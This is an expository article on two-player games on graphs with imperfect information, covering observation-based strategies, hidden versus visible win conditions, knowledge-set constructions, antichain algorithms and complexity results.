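# Winning with Partial Sight: Observation-Based Strategies When the Win Condition Is Hidden

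## What does a player see in a game with imperfect information?

In a game with imperfect information, at least one player has to choose moves without seeing everything that has happened so far. In Battleship, for example, each player fires at a grid where the other has hidden ships. Chess, by contrast, has perfect information because both players see the whole board and every move.

Computer scientists usually study such games on graphs. The players' choices move the game between finitely many states, and a single run can go on forever. Fijalkow (2026), in *Games on Graphs*, traces these models to the study of automata and logic. They were later used in program verification and synthesis (automatically constructing a program from a specification of what it must do). In synthesis, one player represents a control program and the other represents its surroundings. The program wins if it meets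 its specification whatever the surroundings do. Runs are infinite because systems such as thermostats and operating systems are meant to keep running indefinitely.

Such a program rarely sees everything. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007) give two reasons in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*. Sensors have finite precision, and a process can read the public variables of other processes but not their private ones. A player may also be unable to see whether the play counts as a win, or may not know which of several win conditions applies. What a player can still guarantee depends on exactly what it cannot see, so the definitions come first.

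### The graph and the observations

The standard model, in the form Chatterjee and colleagues gave it, is a list of six items:

$$G = \langle L, l_0, \Sigma, \Delta, \mathcal{O}, \gamma \rangle.$$

$L$ is a finite set of states, and $l_0$ is the starting state. $\Sigma$ is a finite set of moves. $\Delta$ is the set of transitions, which are the triples $(\ell, \sigma, \ell')$ such that the move $\sigma$ can take the game from state $\ell$ to state $\ell'$. $\mathcal{O}$ is a finite set of observations, which are what the player sees, and $\gamma$ assigns to each observation the set of states that produce it.

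The model requires every move to be possible in every state, so the game never gets stuck and a player never learns anything from finding a move unavailable. It also requires the observations to partition the states, which means that each state belongs to exactly one observation. Two states with the same observation look alike to the player. If every state has a different observation, the game has perfect information.

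*Games with Imperfect Information*, by Doyen and Raskin, gives an example with three coins on a table. The player cannot see the coins and hears only how many show heads and how many show tails. There are eight arrangements but only four possible announcements, so the player cannot tell apart the three arrangements with exactly one tail, or the three with exactly two.

In each round, Player 1, who has partial sight, names a move $\sigma$. Player 2 then picks which of the $\sigma$-transitions out of the current state the game will follow, and Player 1 receives the observation of the new state. Both players know the graph, and Player 1 lacks only the current position on it.

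This division of labour looks uneven compared with the usual graph game, in which each player owns some of the states and picks an outgoing edge whenever the game reaches one of them. Doyen and Raskin explain the reason in the version of their tutorial published in *Lectures in Game Theory for Computer Scientists* (Apt and Grädel, 2011). A player who does not know the current state cannot pick an edge leading out of it. The player would have to name one edge for every state the game might be in, and the number of such choices grows exponentially with the number of states. Using the same fixed list of named moves in every state avoids this.

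The partition condition is less restrictive than it looks, because a game with overlapping observations can be converted into one that meets it. If a thermometer with error $\varepsilon$ reads $t$, the temperature lies between $t-\varepsilon$ and $t+\varepsilon$. Nearby readings give overlapping ranges, so the ranges do not form a partition. Making the reading part of the state fixes this. Each new state pairs an old state with a compatible reading. Player 2 chooses both, and Player 1 sees only the reading. Chatterjee and colleagues note that the same player can win before and after this change.

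### Strategies that use only what the player has seen

A play is a full run of the game, an infinite sequence $\pi = \ell_0 \sigma_0 \ell_1 \sigma_1 \ell_2 \ldots$ of states and moves. A history is a finite beginning of a play that ends at a state. Player 1 sees a history $\rho$ only as the record $o_0 \sigma_0 o_1 \sigma_1 \ldots o_n$, which replaces each state with its observation. The record keeps the moves because a player remembers what it did. Chatterjee and colleagues write this record as $\gamma^{-1}(\rho)$.

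A pure strategy (often called "deterministic") for Player 1 is a function $\alpha$ that assigns a move to every history. A randomised strategy assigns to every history a probability distribution over moves, from which the player draws its move. Player 2's strategy maps the history and the move Player 1 has just chosen to the next state, or to a distribution over next states.

As it stands, the definition lets Player 1 cheat. A function of the full history can prescribe one move in one state and a different move in another that looks exactly the same. An observation-based strategy is one that respects the player's ignorance:

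$$\text{if } \gamma^{-1}(\rho) = \gamma^{-1}(\rho'), \text{ then } \alpha(\rho) = \alpha(\rho').$$

A player must act the same way after any two histories that look the same to it. If its strategy is randomised, it must use the same distribution over actions after both, though the actions drawn may differ. Two histories look the same only if the player's whole records of them match, so the player may respond differently to the same observation on two occasions if the records differ. *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and omega-regular Objectives* (2024) applies the same condition to games in which each of several players has its own objective.

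### What counts as a win

A player's objective, or win condition, is the set of plays that count as a win for that player. Since plays are infinite, an objective can concern what happens once, always, or in the long run. Most of the literature uses five kinds of objective. The first four are each defined in terms of a set $T$ of states.

- A reachability objective asks the play to visit $T$ at least once. A search robot has to find the missing hiker, and one visit is enough.
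- A safety objective asks the play never to leave $T$, the safe states. A lift must never move with its doors open.
- A Büchi objective asks the play to visit $T$ infinitely often. A traffic light has to keep giving the side road its turn, without end.
- A co-Büchi objective asks the play to visit only $T$ from some point on. A network may misroute messages for a while after a failure but must settle down eventually and stay settled.
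- A parity objective gives every state a number, called its priority, and asks that the smallest number seen infinitely often be even. Give a machine's repair state the number 0, its fault state 1 and ordinary running 2. The objective then demands that if faults keep happening forever, so do repairs.

Parity objectives are useful because they can express every ω-regular objective, that is, every long-run condition that a finite automaton reading an infinite sequence can check. A Büchi objective is a parity objective in which target states have priority 0 and all others have priority 1. In a co-Büchi objective, target states have priority 2 and all others have priority 1. Reachability and safety can also be expressed this way once the graph records whether the play has already entered (or left) $T$.

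Objectives of all five kinds can be either visible or hidden, and this is the most important distinction here. In *The Complexity of Partial-Observation Parity Games*, Chatterjee and Doyen call an objective visible to a player if any two plays that give the player the same observations are either both won or both lost. Otherwise the objective is hidden, meaning that two plays can look identical to the player even though one is won and the other lost. Suppose a robot has to enter a particular room. The objective is visible if a bell rings in that room and nowhere else, but hidden if there is no bell and the room looks like its neighbours.

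When an objective is visible, any two infinite plays with the same sequence of observations have the same outcome. The player may still be unable to tell during the play whether it will win. With a visible Büchi objective, for example, it can check after each round whether it has just seen a target, but it cannot tell from finitely many observations whether it will keep seeing targets forever.

The most widely used form of the model, from 2007, excludes hidden objectives because Chatterjee and colleagues define an objective as a set of sequences of observations and moves, with the states left out. They add that this restriction is essential to their method, and that games with an unobservable win condition are more complicated to solve.

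### How certain a win

A strategy is sure winning if every play consistent with it satisfies the objective, whatever the opponent does. Someone looking for the exit of a finite building who walks down every corridor in turn will surely find it. A strategy is almost-sure winning if it wins with probability 1 against every strategy of the opponent. A player who needs one head and may keep tossing a coin wins almost surely: an endless run of tails is a possible play, but it has probability zero. (Limit-sure winning, weaker again, means that for every margin above zero the player has some strategy that wins with probability within that margin of 1.)

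If a player has a randomised strategy that surely wins, they also have a pure one. After each history, the pure strategy picks one of the moves that the randomised strategy plays with positive probability, choosing the same move after histories that look the same to the player. Every play it allows was already possible under the randomised strategy, so every play is a win. This argument fails for almost-sure winning, and in some games a player can win with probability 1 by randomising but not with any pure strategy.

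The model described so far is a one-sided game, meaning that only Player 1 has partial sight. Real opponents do not see everything either, but Chatterjee and Doyen conclude that limiting Player 2's view does not change whether Player 1 has a sure win. If a pure strategy of Player 1 is not sure winning, some losing play is consistent with it, and Player 2 can follow that play step by step with little more than a count of the rounds. Once probabilities are involved, this conclusion no longer holds, and an opponent who sees everything can be stronger than one who does not.

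Results about these games often give a complexity class, which describes how the work of deciding who wins grows with the size of the game. P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in time polynomial in the size of the input. NP contains those for which every "yes" answer has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. EXPTIME contains those that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, such as $2^n$ steps for an input of size $n$. Each class contains the ones before it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it. Since P and EXPTIME are known to differ, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for an EXPTIME-complete problem. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer on every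 input, even with unlimited time.

Partial sight alone can make a game much harder to solve. When the input is the game graph itself, deciding whether a player can surely reach a target is in P under perfect information and EXPTIME-complete under imperfect information.

### Not seeing the state, and not knowing the game

Everything so far assumes that both players know the rules: the graph, the moves, and what counts as a win. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) distinguishes imperfect from incomplete information in a footnote that later authors have mostly followed. Information is imperfect when players do not know all the earlier moves, including moves of chance, and incomplete when they do not know the rules, which include the other players' payoffs and even their own.

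Li, Zanuttini and Ventos remark in *Combinatorial Games with Incomplete Information* that people frequently confuse imperfect and incomplete information. The same confusion appears in the literature on graph games. For example, the bibliography of Doyen and Raskin's chapter lists the 2007 paper on imperfect information under a title that says "incomplete information". Checking a paper's definitions is therefore safer than relying on its title.

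Harsanyi was interested in the distinction because the second kind of ignorance seemed intractable. When two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs, what the first firm should do depends on what it expects the second firm's costs to be, on what it thinks the second firm expects the first firm's costs to be, and so on without end. A theory that modeled each level would need endlessly nested probability distributions.

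Harsanyi turned incomplete information into imperfect information. He first reduced every kind of ignorance about the game to ignorance about payoffs. Players may not know what physical outcome their choices produce, how much someone values an outcome, or which strategies someone has available. The first two are ignorance about payoffs because a payoff is the value of an outcome. The third can be treated the same way by assuming that the doubtful strategy is available but giving it a payoff so low that the player would never use it.

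Harsanyi then added an opening move, a lottery that draws the unknown facts before anyone acts. Each player sees only its own part of the result, which Harsanyi called the player's type. In the price war, the lottery draws each firm's costs and how much each firm knows about the other. Both firms know all the rules of this enlarged game but not the full result of one past event, the lottery, and that is ordinary imperfect information. In the smallest possible version, given in the lecture notes *Bayesian Games*, uncertainty over whether a rival has low or high costs becomes uncertainty over whether nature chose $L$ or $H$ at the start.

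The conversion requires that every player know the odds of the lottery, and that the players' differing expectations all be derivable from that single distribution by conditioning on what each has seen. Harsanyi was clear that this is a real restriction. If the expectations are inconsistent with one another, no such lottery exists and the game cannot be converted.

The same idea works on a graph. Suppose there are $k$ possible goals $\varphi_1, \ldots, \varphi_k$ and Player 1 does not know which one counts. We make $k$ copies of the graph, so that each state is a pair $(\ell, i)$, where $\ell$ is a state of the original graph and $i$ is the copy. An opening move chooses $i$, no later move changes it, and $(\ell, i)$ has the same observation as $\ell$. Player 1 wins a play in copy $i$ if its sequence of original states belongs to $\varphi_i$. The result is a single game whose objective everyone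 knows, and the only thing Player 1 cannot see is which copy the play is in.

That new objective will usually be hidden, even if each of the original goals was visible. A play that satisfies $\varphi_1$ but not $\varphi_2$ exists in both copies, looks the same in both, and wins in only one, so a player who doesn't know the goal can't see whether they have won.

Who makes the opening move is a separate choice. Harsanyi gave it to chance, with known odds, because his players maximise their expected payoff. Such players can average over any fact that nobody knows, as Harsanyi did with payoff parameters hidden from everyone. A player who wants a sure win cannot do this, because they must fully meet even a goal that has only one chance in a hundred of being in force. The odds therefore don't matter, and the opening move can just as well be treated as the opponent's.

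Li and colleagues study perhaps the purest form of imperfect information. In their games, nature picks a "world" at the start, every later move is public, and the world affects only the rewards at the end. They prove that finding the best guaranteed reward in these games is in general just as hard as in games with hidden moves and dice, and conclude that the difficulty comes from the missing knowledge alone.

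### Three ways for winning to be out of sight

Most of the games above are zero-sum, meaning one player wins exactly when the other loses. Player 2's objective is then the complement of Player 1's, the set of all plays not in Player 1's objective. If Player 1 has to reach $T$, Player 2 has to keep the play outside $T$, which is a safety objective. The complement of a Büchi objective is a co-Büchi objective, and the complement of a parity objective is another parity objective, with every number raised by one.

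In a zero-sum game, the players' goals are exact opposites, so a player who knows one goal knows both. A player unsure which of two conditions it must meet is equally unsure which of two conditions its opponent is trying to meet. A player can know its own goal but not its opponent's only when the two goals are not exact opposites.

This leaves three cases.

- The player knows its objective but cannot observe the outcome. The objective is hidden in the sense defined above, as with the robot and the disconnected bell.
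- The opponent fixes the goal in secret. There are several possible goals, one is in force from the start, and the player has to act without knowing which. The game is still zero-sum, and the conversion with copies applies.
- The opponent has an unknown aim that need not oppose the player's. Asta and Avni (2026), in *Playing Against a Partially-Known Opponent*, have the example of a warehouse where a new delivery robot must avoid colliding with an old one. The old robot is not trying to cause a crash. It takes a shortest route to some package, and the new robot does not know which.

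In the warehouse, the new robot can fully observe its own objective, since it will notice a collision, but it cannot see the other robot's destination. Asta and Avni model this by giving the opponent a secret "colour", a fixed way of behaving, and the player knows what every colour would do at every point on the graph. The opponent can reveal its colour as it moves, because each choice it makes at a junction rules out the colours that would have gone elsewhere, whereas a purely hostile opponent with a free choice of moves offers no such evidence.

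### Two boxes

In the smallest game with all the relevant features, an opponent hides a prize in box A or box B while the player is not looking, and the player gets one guess.

The game graph has a start state, states $A$ and $B$ for the two hiding places, and two final states, *found* and *missed*, which the game never leaves. The player has two moves, $a$ and $b$. At the start, the opponent chooses whether the game goes to $A$ or $B$, whichever move the player makes. From $A$, move $a$ leads to *found* and $b$ to *missed*, and from $B$ the results are swapped. States $A$ and $B$ share one observation, "closed", and every other state has its own. The objective, reaching *found*, is visible.

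A strategy that could see the true state would play $a$ in $A$ and $b$ in $B$ and never lose. An observation-based strategy can't do this, because the histories ending in $A$ and $B$ give the same record and the player must make the same guess after both. Guessing $a$ loses in $B$ and guessing $b$ loses in $A$, so the player has no sure win. This is true even if the opponent can't know the guess in advance, because a sure win has to hold against every strategy the opponent might use, including one that happens to pick the box where the guess is wrong.

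The opponent has no sure win either, since for each hiding place there is a guess that finds the prize. By contrast, in a game with perfect information and any objective in the standard classes, one of the two players has a sure win.

A coin toss does better than nothing. If the player guesses $a$ with probability $p$, it wins with probability $p$ when the prize is in A and $1-p$ when it is in B, so it can guarantee no more than

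$$\min(p,\, 1-p),$$

which is largest at $p = \tfrac12$. The fair coin wins half the time wherever the prize is, and no strategy guarantees more.

The calculation does not depend on what the boxes stand for. If the opponent leaves both boxes empty and secretly writes down which one *counts*, the graph is the same, although the player is now uncertain about the goal. Asta and Avni get the same number for an opponent heading for one of two targets. The player has to commit first and has no sure win, but tossing a fair coin wins with probability one half. They add a variant in which chance draws the target with equal odds. Either fixed choice then wins half the time, so the player does not need to randomize as it would against a hostile opponent.

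If the player can instead guess as often as it likes while the prize stays put, *missed* disappears from the graph, and a wrong guess leads from $A$ back to $A$ or from $B$ back to $B$. The player opens box A and, if it is empty, opens box B. The first guess finds the prize if it is in A, and the second finds it if it is in B. Both plays reach *found*, so this strategy is a sure win in at most two guesses. Tossing a fresh coin for each guess also wins with probability 1, but only almost surely, because the coin could in principle select the empty box every time.

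Opening both boxes in turn requires memory. The player sees "closed" before each guess, so a strategy that used only the latest observation would have to open the same box both times. With the full record, the player can distinguish the second guess from the first because the record then includes the failed guess. That failure also shrinks the player's knowledge set, the set of states the game could be in, from $\{A, B\}$ to $\{B\}$. If the opponent may move the prize between guesses, finding a box empty doesn't rule out either location for the next guess, and opening both in turn no longer guarantees finding the prize.

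## How can a player who sees only part of the game work out a sure win?

In the box game with repeated guesses, a player who opens box A and finds it empty knows that the prize is in B. It works this out from its own move, what it saw afterwards and the rules, and a player can do the same in any game on a finite graph. *The Complexity of Two-Player Games of Incomplete Information* (Reif, 1984) uses this reasoning to solve games. Its method replaces the state the player cannot see with the set of states the player cannot rule out, then solves the new game as if nothing were hidden. Reif treated safety objectives, and Chatterjee and colleagues extended the method to every visible objective. The method does not carry over directly to hidden objectives, so every objective below is visible.

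### Keeping the knowledge set up to date

At the start the player knows that the game is in $l_0$, so its knowledge set is $\{l_0\}$. Suppose that some rounds later the knowledge set is $K$, and the player makes the move $\sigma$ and receives the observation $o$. Its new knowledge set is

$$K' = \mathrm{Post}_\sigma(K) \cap \gamma(o).$$

Here $\mathrm{Post}_\sigma(K)$ is the set of all states that a $\sigma$-transition can reach from some state in $K$, and $\gamma(o)$ is the set of states that produce $o$. The player finds every state that could follow from the candidate states, then discards those that do not match what it sees.

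The three-coin game in Doyen and Raskin's tutorial illustrates the rule. Suppose the player knows only the announcement "one head, two tails", so its knowledge set is $\{HTT, THT, TTH\}$. It turns over the first coin, and the candidates become $TTT$, $HHT$ and $HTH$. If it now hears "three tails", it knows the position exactly. If it hears "two heads, one tail", $HHT$ and $HTH$ remain. If the opponent then swaps two coins of its choice, the announcement stays the same, but $THH$ also becomes possible and the player is back to three candidates.

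The knowledge set contains the states the game could be in now. It leaves out how the game got there, so it is much smaller than the full record, which grows with every round. A graph with $n$ states has only $2^n - 1$ nonempty sets of states, so there are finitely many possible knowledge sets, however long the play lasts.

### A game played on knowledge sets

Since knowledge changes by a fixed rule, it can serve as the position in a new game. The subset construction builds this knowledge game, which Chatterjee and colleagues write as $G^{\mathsf K}$. Its states are the nonempty sets of states of the original game $G$, and it starts in $\{l_0\}$. In each round, Player 1 names a move $\sigma$, as in $G$. Player 2 then picks an observation instead of a state. If the current set is $s$, Player 2 may pick any observation $o$ that some state in $\mathrm{Post}_\sigma(s)$ produces, and the game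 goes to $\mathrm{Post}_\sigma(s) \cap \gamma(o)$. Both players see the current set, so the knowledge game has perfect information.

A visible objective carries over to the knowledge game because the observations partition the states. Each set that the knowledge game reaches lies inside a single observation, so a play has a definite sequence of observations and moves, which is all a visible objective depends on. With a hidden parity objective, one knowledge set might contain both a state with priority 0 and one with priority 1, so no single priority would be correct for the set.

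Chatterjee and colleagues prove that Player 1 has an observation-based sure-winning strategy in $G$ exactly when it has a sure-winning strategy in $G^{\mathsf K}$.

For one half of the proof, suppose Player 1 has a sure-winning strategy in the knowledge game. In the original game, it keeps track of its knowledge set and makes the move that this strategy prescribes. The resulting strategy is observation-based because the same record always gives the same knowledge set. In any play of $G$ that the resulting strategy allows, the player's successive knowledge sets form a play of $G^{\mathsf K}$ with the same moves and observations. Player 1 wins this play of $G^{\mathsf K}$, and since the objective is visible, it wins the original play too.

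For the other direction, suppose Player 1 has an observation-based sure-winning strategy in $G$. In the knowledge game, Player 1 makes the move this strategy would make after the same moves and observations. Suppose Player 1 loses some play $s_0 \sigma_0 s_1 \sigma_1 \ldots$ of knowledge sets this way. A play in $G$ with the same moves and observations would give a contradiction, because the original strategy would allow that play and lose it.

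Any finite part of such a play is easy to find. By the definition of a knowledge set, each state in $s_n$ is the last state of some real history that fits the record up to round $n$. But the history found for round $n$ may have no continuation that fits round $n+1$. For example, two states $x$ and $y$ might look alike, where $x$ can go to $x$ or $y$, but $y$ can only go to a third state that looks different. The game starts in $x$, and the player keeps seeing the observation that $x$ and $y$ share. After the first round, the player's knowledge set is always $\{x, y\}$. Yet no history that ends in $y$ can be continued to fit the record, because the next observation would be different, so only the play that stays in $x$ forever fits the whole record.

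König's lemma ensures that at least one such play always exists. By this lemma, an infinite tree in which every node has finitely many children contains an infinite branch. Chatterjee and colleagues apply it to a graph with a point $(\ell, i)$ for every state $\ell$ in $s_i$, and an arrow from $(\ell, i)$ to $(\ell', i+1)$ whenever the move $\sigma_i$ can take the game from $\ell$ to $\ell'$. The graph has infinitely many points, all reachable from the start, and each point has at most as many outgoing arrows as the game has states. The graph therefore contains an infinite path, which is the losing play needed for the proof.

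Reif's proof for safety objectives does not need this step. A play that violates a safety objective does so at a particular round, so the finite history up to that round is enough to show the violation. This argument does not carry over to Büchi objectives, because a play can violate one without doing so at any particular round.

The use of König's lemma depends on the graph being finite, and the theorem is false without that assumption. Suppose the opponent secretly picks any whole number at the start, and a bell rings after that many rounds. A player who only has to hear the bell is sure to win. But after any number of silent rounds, a larger number is still possible, so the knowledge set never becomes empty and Player 2 can keep choosing "silence" in the knowledge game forever. The player therefore loses the knowledge game through an endlessly silent play that matches no play of the original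 game.

Even on finite graphs, the theorem covers only Player 1's sure wins. In the knowledge game, as in any game with perfect information and a standard objective, one of the players has a sure win, but in the original game neither may have one. The knowledge game is easier for Player 2, who can put off decisions. In the original one-guess box game, Player 2 has to hide the prize before the guess. In the knowledge game, Player 1 guesses from $\{A, B\}$, and Player 2 then chooses whether the result is *found* or *missed*, which amounts to placing the prize after hearing the guess. This delay doesn't affect whether Player 1 has a sure win, because a sure-winning strategy has to succeed for every hiding place.

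### Listening at the boxes

A variant of the one-guess box game adds a third move, *listen*, which reveals which box is the right one. Listening in state $A$ leads to a new state $A'$, where the player hears a rattle from box A, and listening in $B$ leads to $B'$, where the rattle comes from box B. The two rattles are different observations. Guesses work the same way from $A'$ and $B'$ as from $A$ and $B$, and listening again changes nothing. The goal is still to reach *found*.

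The game now has seven states and therefore 127 nonempty sets of states, but the player's knowledge can only ever be one of six.

| Knowledge set | How the player gets there | Sure win? | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| {*start*} | the game begins | yes | any |
| {A, B} | the opponent has hidden the prize | yes | *listen* |
| {A′} | a rattle from box A | yes | *a* |
| {B′} | a rattle from box B | yes | *b* |
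| {*found*} | a right guess | yes, already won | any |
| {*missed*} | a wrong guess | no | none helps |

The player can find the winning sets by working backwards from the target. The set {*found*} is winning by definition. The sets $\{A'\}$ and $\{B'\}$ are winning because guessing $a$ from the first or $b$ from the second is certain to lead to {*found*}. From $\{A, B\}$ the player listens, and both possible observations lead to a set already known to be winning, so this set is winning too. Every move from {*start*} leads to $\{A, B\}$, so the player has a sure win.

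Without *listen*, no move from $\{A, B\}$ is certain to reach a winning set, so neither $\{A, B\}$ nor {*start*} is winning. The player could win from $\{A\}$ or $\{B\}$, but one requires $a$ and the other $b$, and the player never learns which state the game is in.

A sensor that is nearly always right would not restore the sure win. If the rattle came from the wrong box once in a hundred times, a player who heard it from box A would still have to allow for a prize in box B. The knowledge set would still cover both boxes, because it includes every possibility, however unlikely.

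### Storing only the largest winning sets

The box game needs six knowledge sets, but a game with 50 states could need up to $2^{50} - 1$, about a million billion. Listing them all is impractical for large games, and a simple fact about knowledge makes it unnecessary.

Every nonempty subset of a winning knowledge set is also winning. Suppose the player has a sure win when it knows only that the game is in some state of $S$, and it then learns that the state lies in a nonempty subset $S' \subseteq S$. It can keep the same strategy, because every play that can still happen was possible before, and the strategy wins all of those.

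An algorithm can therefore store only the maximal winning sets, those that no larger winning set contains. These sets form an antichain, meaning that none of them contains another. To test whether a knowledge set is winning, the algorithm checks whether some member of the antichain contains it.

Chatterjee and colleagues compute the antichain without ever building the knowledge game. They use a predecessor operator, which takes an antichain $q$ of sets from which the player can already win and finds the sets from which one move is certain to lead into them:

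$$\lceil \mathsf{CPre} \rceil(q) = \lceil \{\, s \mid \exists \sigma\; \forall o\; \exists s' \in q : \mathrm{Post}_\sigma(s) \cap \gamma(o) \subseteq s' \,\} \rceil.$$

The outer brackets $\lceil\;\rceil$ mean "keep only the maximal sets". A set $s$ qualifies if there is a move $\sigma$ such that, whichever observation follows, the updated knowledge set is contained in some member of $q$. The move must be the same for every state in $s$, since the player can't tell those states apart when it chooses. The member of $q$ can depend on the observation, since the player has seen the observation by then.

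For a reachability objective, the algorithm starts with the target and applies the operator repeatedly, each time adding the sets it finds and discarding any set contained in another. In the box game with listening, the antichain develops as follows.

| Step | Antichain | Move that wins from the new sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {*found*} | already won |
| 2 | {A, A′, *found*} and {B, B′, *found*} | *a* for the first, *b* for the second |
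| 3 | {A, B, A′, B′, *found*} | *listen* |
| 4 | {*start*, A, B, A′, B′, *found*} | *listen* |

A fifth step adds nothing, so the computation stops. Some of these sets mix states that look different, which no player would confuse. The operator allows such mixtures because they save space and the next observation would separate the states anyway. The final antichain has one member, which stands for all 63 of its nonempty subsets. Since that member contains *start*, the player has a sure win. Without the listening move, the computation stops after step 2 with {A, *found*} and {B, *found*}. Neither contains *start*, and no third set covers both boxes.

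The same operator handles the other objectives. For a safety objective, the algorithm works in the opposite direction, starting with all safe states and repeatedly removing whatever the player cannot be sure of keeping safe for one more round. A Büchi objective needs two nested loops. The inner loop finds the sets from which the player can force a visit to a target and still be in a promising set afterwards. The outer loop discards the rest and reruns the inner loop with the shorter list of promising sets. Parity objectives need more nested loops as the number of priorities grows. Chatterjee and colleagues write these loops as formulas of the μ-calculus, a logic for repeated calculations of this kind, and prove that each formula gives the same answer on antichains as on the full list of knowledge sets.

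The saving is not guaranteed. An antichain of subsets of an $n$-element set can have as many as $\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$ members, which still grows exponentially with $n$. For $n = 20$, this maximum is 184,756, out of about a million subsets. Antichains help in games where a few large sets cover most of the winning positions. Chatterjee and colleagues had some reason to expect this to be common. They had used antichains to decide whether a finite automaton accepts every input, and they called the first experiments very promising.

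### From winning sets to a winning strategy

A player can know which sets are winning and still not know how to win. In the box game, the final antichain has a single member, and the move attached to it is *listen*. A player who looked only at that antichain could listen in every round, staying within the winning sets without ever opening a box.

For reachability, the player can fix this by keeping the antichains from all the steps, along with the move attached to each set. The player finds the earliest step at which some set contains its current knowledge set, and makes the move attached to that set. When its knowledge set is $\{A, B\}$, the earliest such step is step 3, so it listens. If it then hears a rattle from box A, its knowledge set becomes $\{A'\}$. The earliest step with a set containing $\{A'\}$ is step 2, so it plays $a$. Each move takes the player to an earlier step, so it must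 eventually reach the target.

Parity objectives are harder because progress towards one visit must not spoil the conditions that hold in the long run. Berwanger, Chatterjee and colleagues (2008) address them in *Strategy Construction for Parity Games with Imperfect Information*, noting that one cannot recover the winning strategies from the 2007 antichain algorithm. The usual method for perfect information finds the region from which a player can force a visit to certain states, removes that region, and solves what is left. Antichains rely on a collection of sets being closed under taking subsets, so that its maximal members describe it. Under partial sight, removal breaks this property when it takes out a small set but leaves a larger one that contains it. Berwanger and colleagues avoid the removal by recursively splitting the game into games that combine reachability, safety and a simpler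 parity objective. They also implemented the procedure, and knew of no earlier implementation for parity games with imperfect information.

The theorem about the knowledge game also shows that, for all five kinds of objective, a player with partial sight who has a sure win needs to remember only its current knowledge set, not the record. This is because a player who can win a parity game with perfect information can do so with a strategy that depends only on the current state, and in the knowledge game that state is the knowledge set.

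### Why the opponent's eyesight does not matter

A sure win is as hard to achieve against an opponent who sees little as against one who sees everything, because the opponent needs very little information to follow a play that the player loses.

If a pure observation-based strategy $\alpha$ is not sure winning, it allows at least one losing play, $\ell_0 \sigma_0 \ell_1 \sigma_1 \ldots$ Chatterjee and colleagues use this play to define a strategy for the opponent. If the game is in $\ell_n$ after $n$ rounds and Player 1 makes the move $\sigma_n$, the opponent goes to $\ell_{n+1}$. In any other situation, the opponent makes any legal move. Because $\alpha$ does not randomize, the game follows the losing play exactly, and Player 1 loses. Chatterjee and colleagues call this kind of opponent strategy a counting strategy because it uses only the current state, Player 1's latest move and the number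 of rounds played.

The count is needed because the game can return to the same state when the script calls for a different action. Suppose the opponent hides the prize again after every miss, and the player's script is to open box A in odd rounds and box B in even rounds. The opponent can beat this script by hiding the prize in B in odd rounds and in A in even rounds. The game is in the same state at each hiding, so the opponent needs the round number to choose the right box.

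The opponent does not even need to see the current state. Against a fixed pure strategy, the opponent's scripted sequence of moves determines the state in every round, so an opponent who chooses among named moves, as Player 1 does, could follow the script without observing the game. Someone designing a controller that must never fail can therefore omit from the model what the environment can sense.

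There may be no single script that beats every strategy of Player 1. The opponent can therefore have a script that beats each one and still have no sure win of its own.

### What partial sight costs

Chatterjee and Doyen give the complexity of deciding whether Player 1 has a sure win. With perfect information, an algorithm can solve reachability and safety games in time proportional to the size of the graph, and Büchi and co-Büchi games in time proportional to the square of that size. With partial sight, the problem is EXPTIME-complete for all five kinds of objective, whether or not the opponent sees everything.

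Exponential time is enough to solve the knowledge game. The game has fewer than $2^n$ states, and a reachability game can be solved in time linear in its size, so the total time is at most exponential in $n$. For parity objectives with $d$ priorities, even an algorithm that takes about $N^d$ steps on a graph with $N$ states would be fast enough, since $(2^n)^d = 2^{nd}$ is still exponential in the size of the original game.

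Parity games with perfect information are in both NP and coNP, which means that an algorithm can check a proof of either a "yes" or a "no" answer in polynomial time. The proof is a strategy for the winning player that fixes one move per state. When Chatterjee and Doyen wrote their survey, nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for solving these games. A quasipolynomial algorithm published in 2017 takes about $n^{\log m + 6}$ steps for $n$ states and $m$ different priorities, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

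Van der Heijden (2025), in *Attractors Is All You Need*, announced a polynomial-time algorithm that works directly on parity games. But eleven months later, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) still gave quasipolynomial time as the known result for these games. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of manuscripts that an internal OpenAI model produced, also lists quasipolynomial algorithms for them.

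A polynomial bound then came from work on mean-payoff games, in which every edge carries a reward and one player tries to raise the long-run average reward while the other tries to lower it. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) solves these games in $N^{O(2^k)}$ operations, where $N$ measures the size of the graph and $k$ is the number of states at which the next edge is random. When there are no such states, $k$ is 0 and the bound is polynomial. One of the paper's main tools is a search procedure adapted from OpenAI's work.

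A long-known translation turns parity games into mean-payoff games. In a graph with $n$ states and priorities up to $d$, every edge leaving a state of priority $p$ gets the reward $(-1)^p\, n^{d-p}$. Both players can play a mean-payoff game optimally with one fixed move per state, and the play then eventually repeats a cycle that visits no state twice. On that cycle, the smallest priority gives the reward with the largest absolute value, and the rewards from the at most $n-1$ other states are too small to outweigh it. The average is therefore positive when the smallest priority is even and negative when it is odd. These rewards can be very large, which made the translation useless for older algorithms whose running time grew in proportion to them. The number of operations in Lu and colleagues' algorithm does not depend on the size of the rewards, so parity games with perfect information also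 have a polynomial-time algorithm. For all five objectives, partial sight therefore turns a problem in P into one that is provably outside it.

The proof that no faster method exists goes back to Reif, and Chatterjee and colleagues give a detailed version for reachability. It builds a small game that forces the player to keep track of a large memory. The proof uses an alternating Turing machine, a computer whose choices are split between two sides, one trying to make the machine accept its input and the other trying to prevent this. With a polynomial amount of memory, such machines can solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME. So if every run of such a machine can be turned into a partial-sight game of polynomial size, solving these games is as hard as any problem in EXPTIME.

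A machine with $p$ memory cells has exponentially many possible memory contents, so the game can't have a state for each. Player 2 can instead secretly choose one cell at the start for the game to monitor. A state of the game then consists of the machine's internal state, the position of its read-write head, the number of the monitored cell and the symbol in that cell. Player 1 sees only the first two. In every round, Player 1 must announce the symbol under the head, and loses if the announcement is wrong while the head is on the monitored cell. Player 1 also makes the choices for the side trying to make the machine accept, and wins if it does. Player 2 makes the other side's choices, which Player 1 can see.

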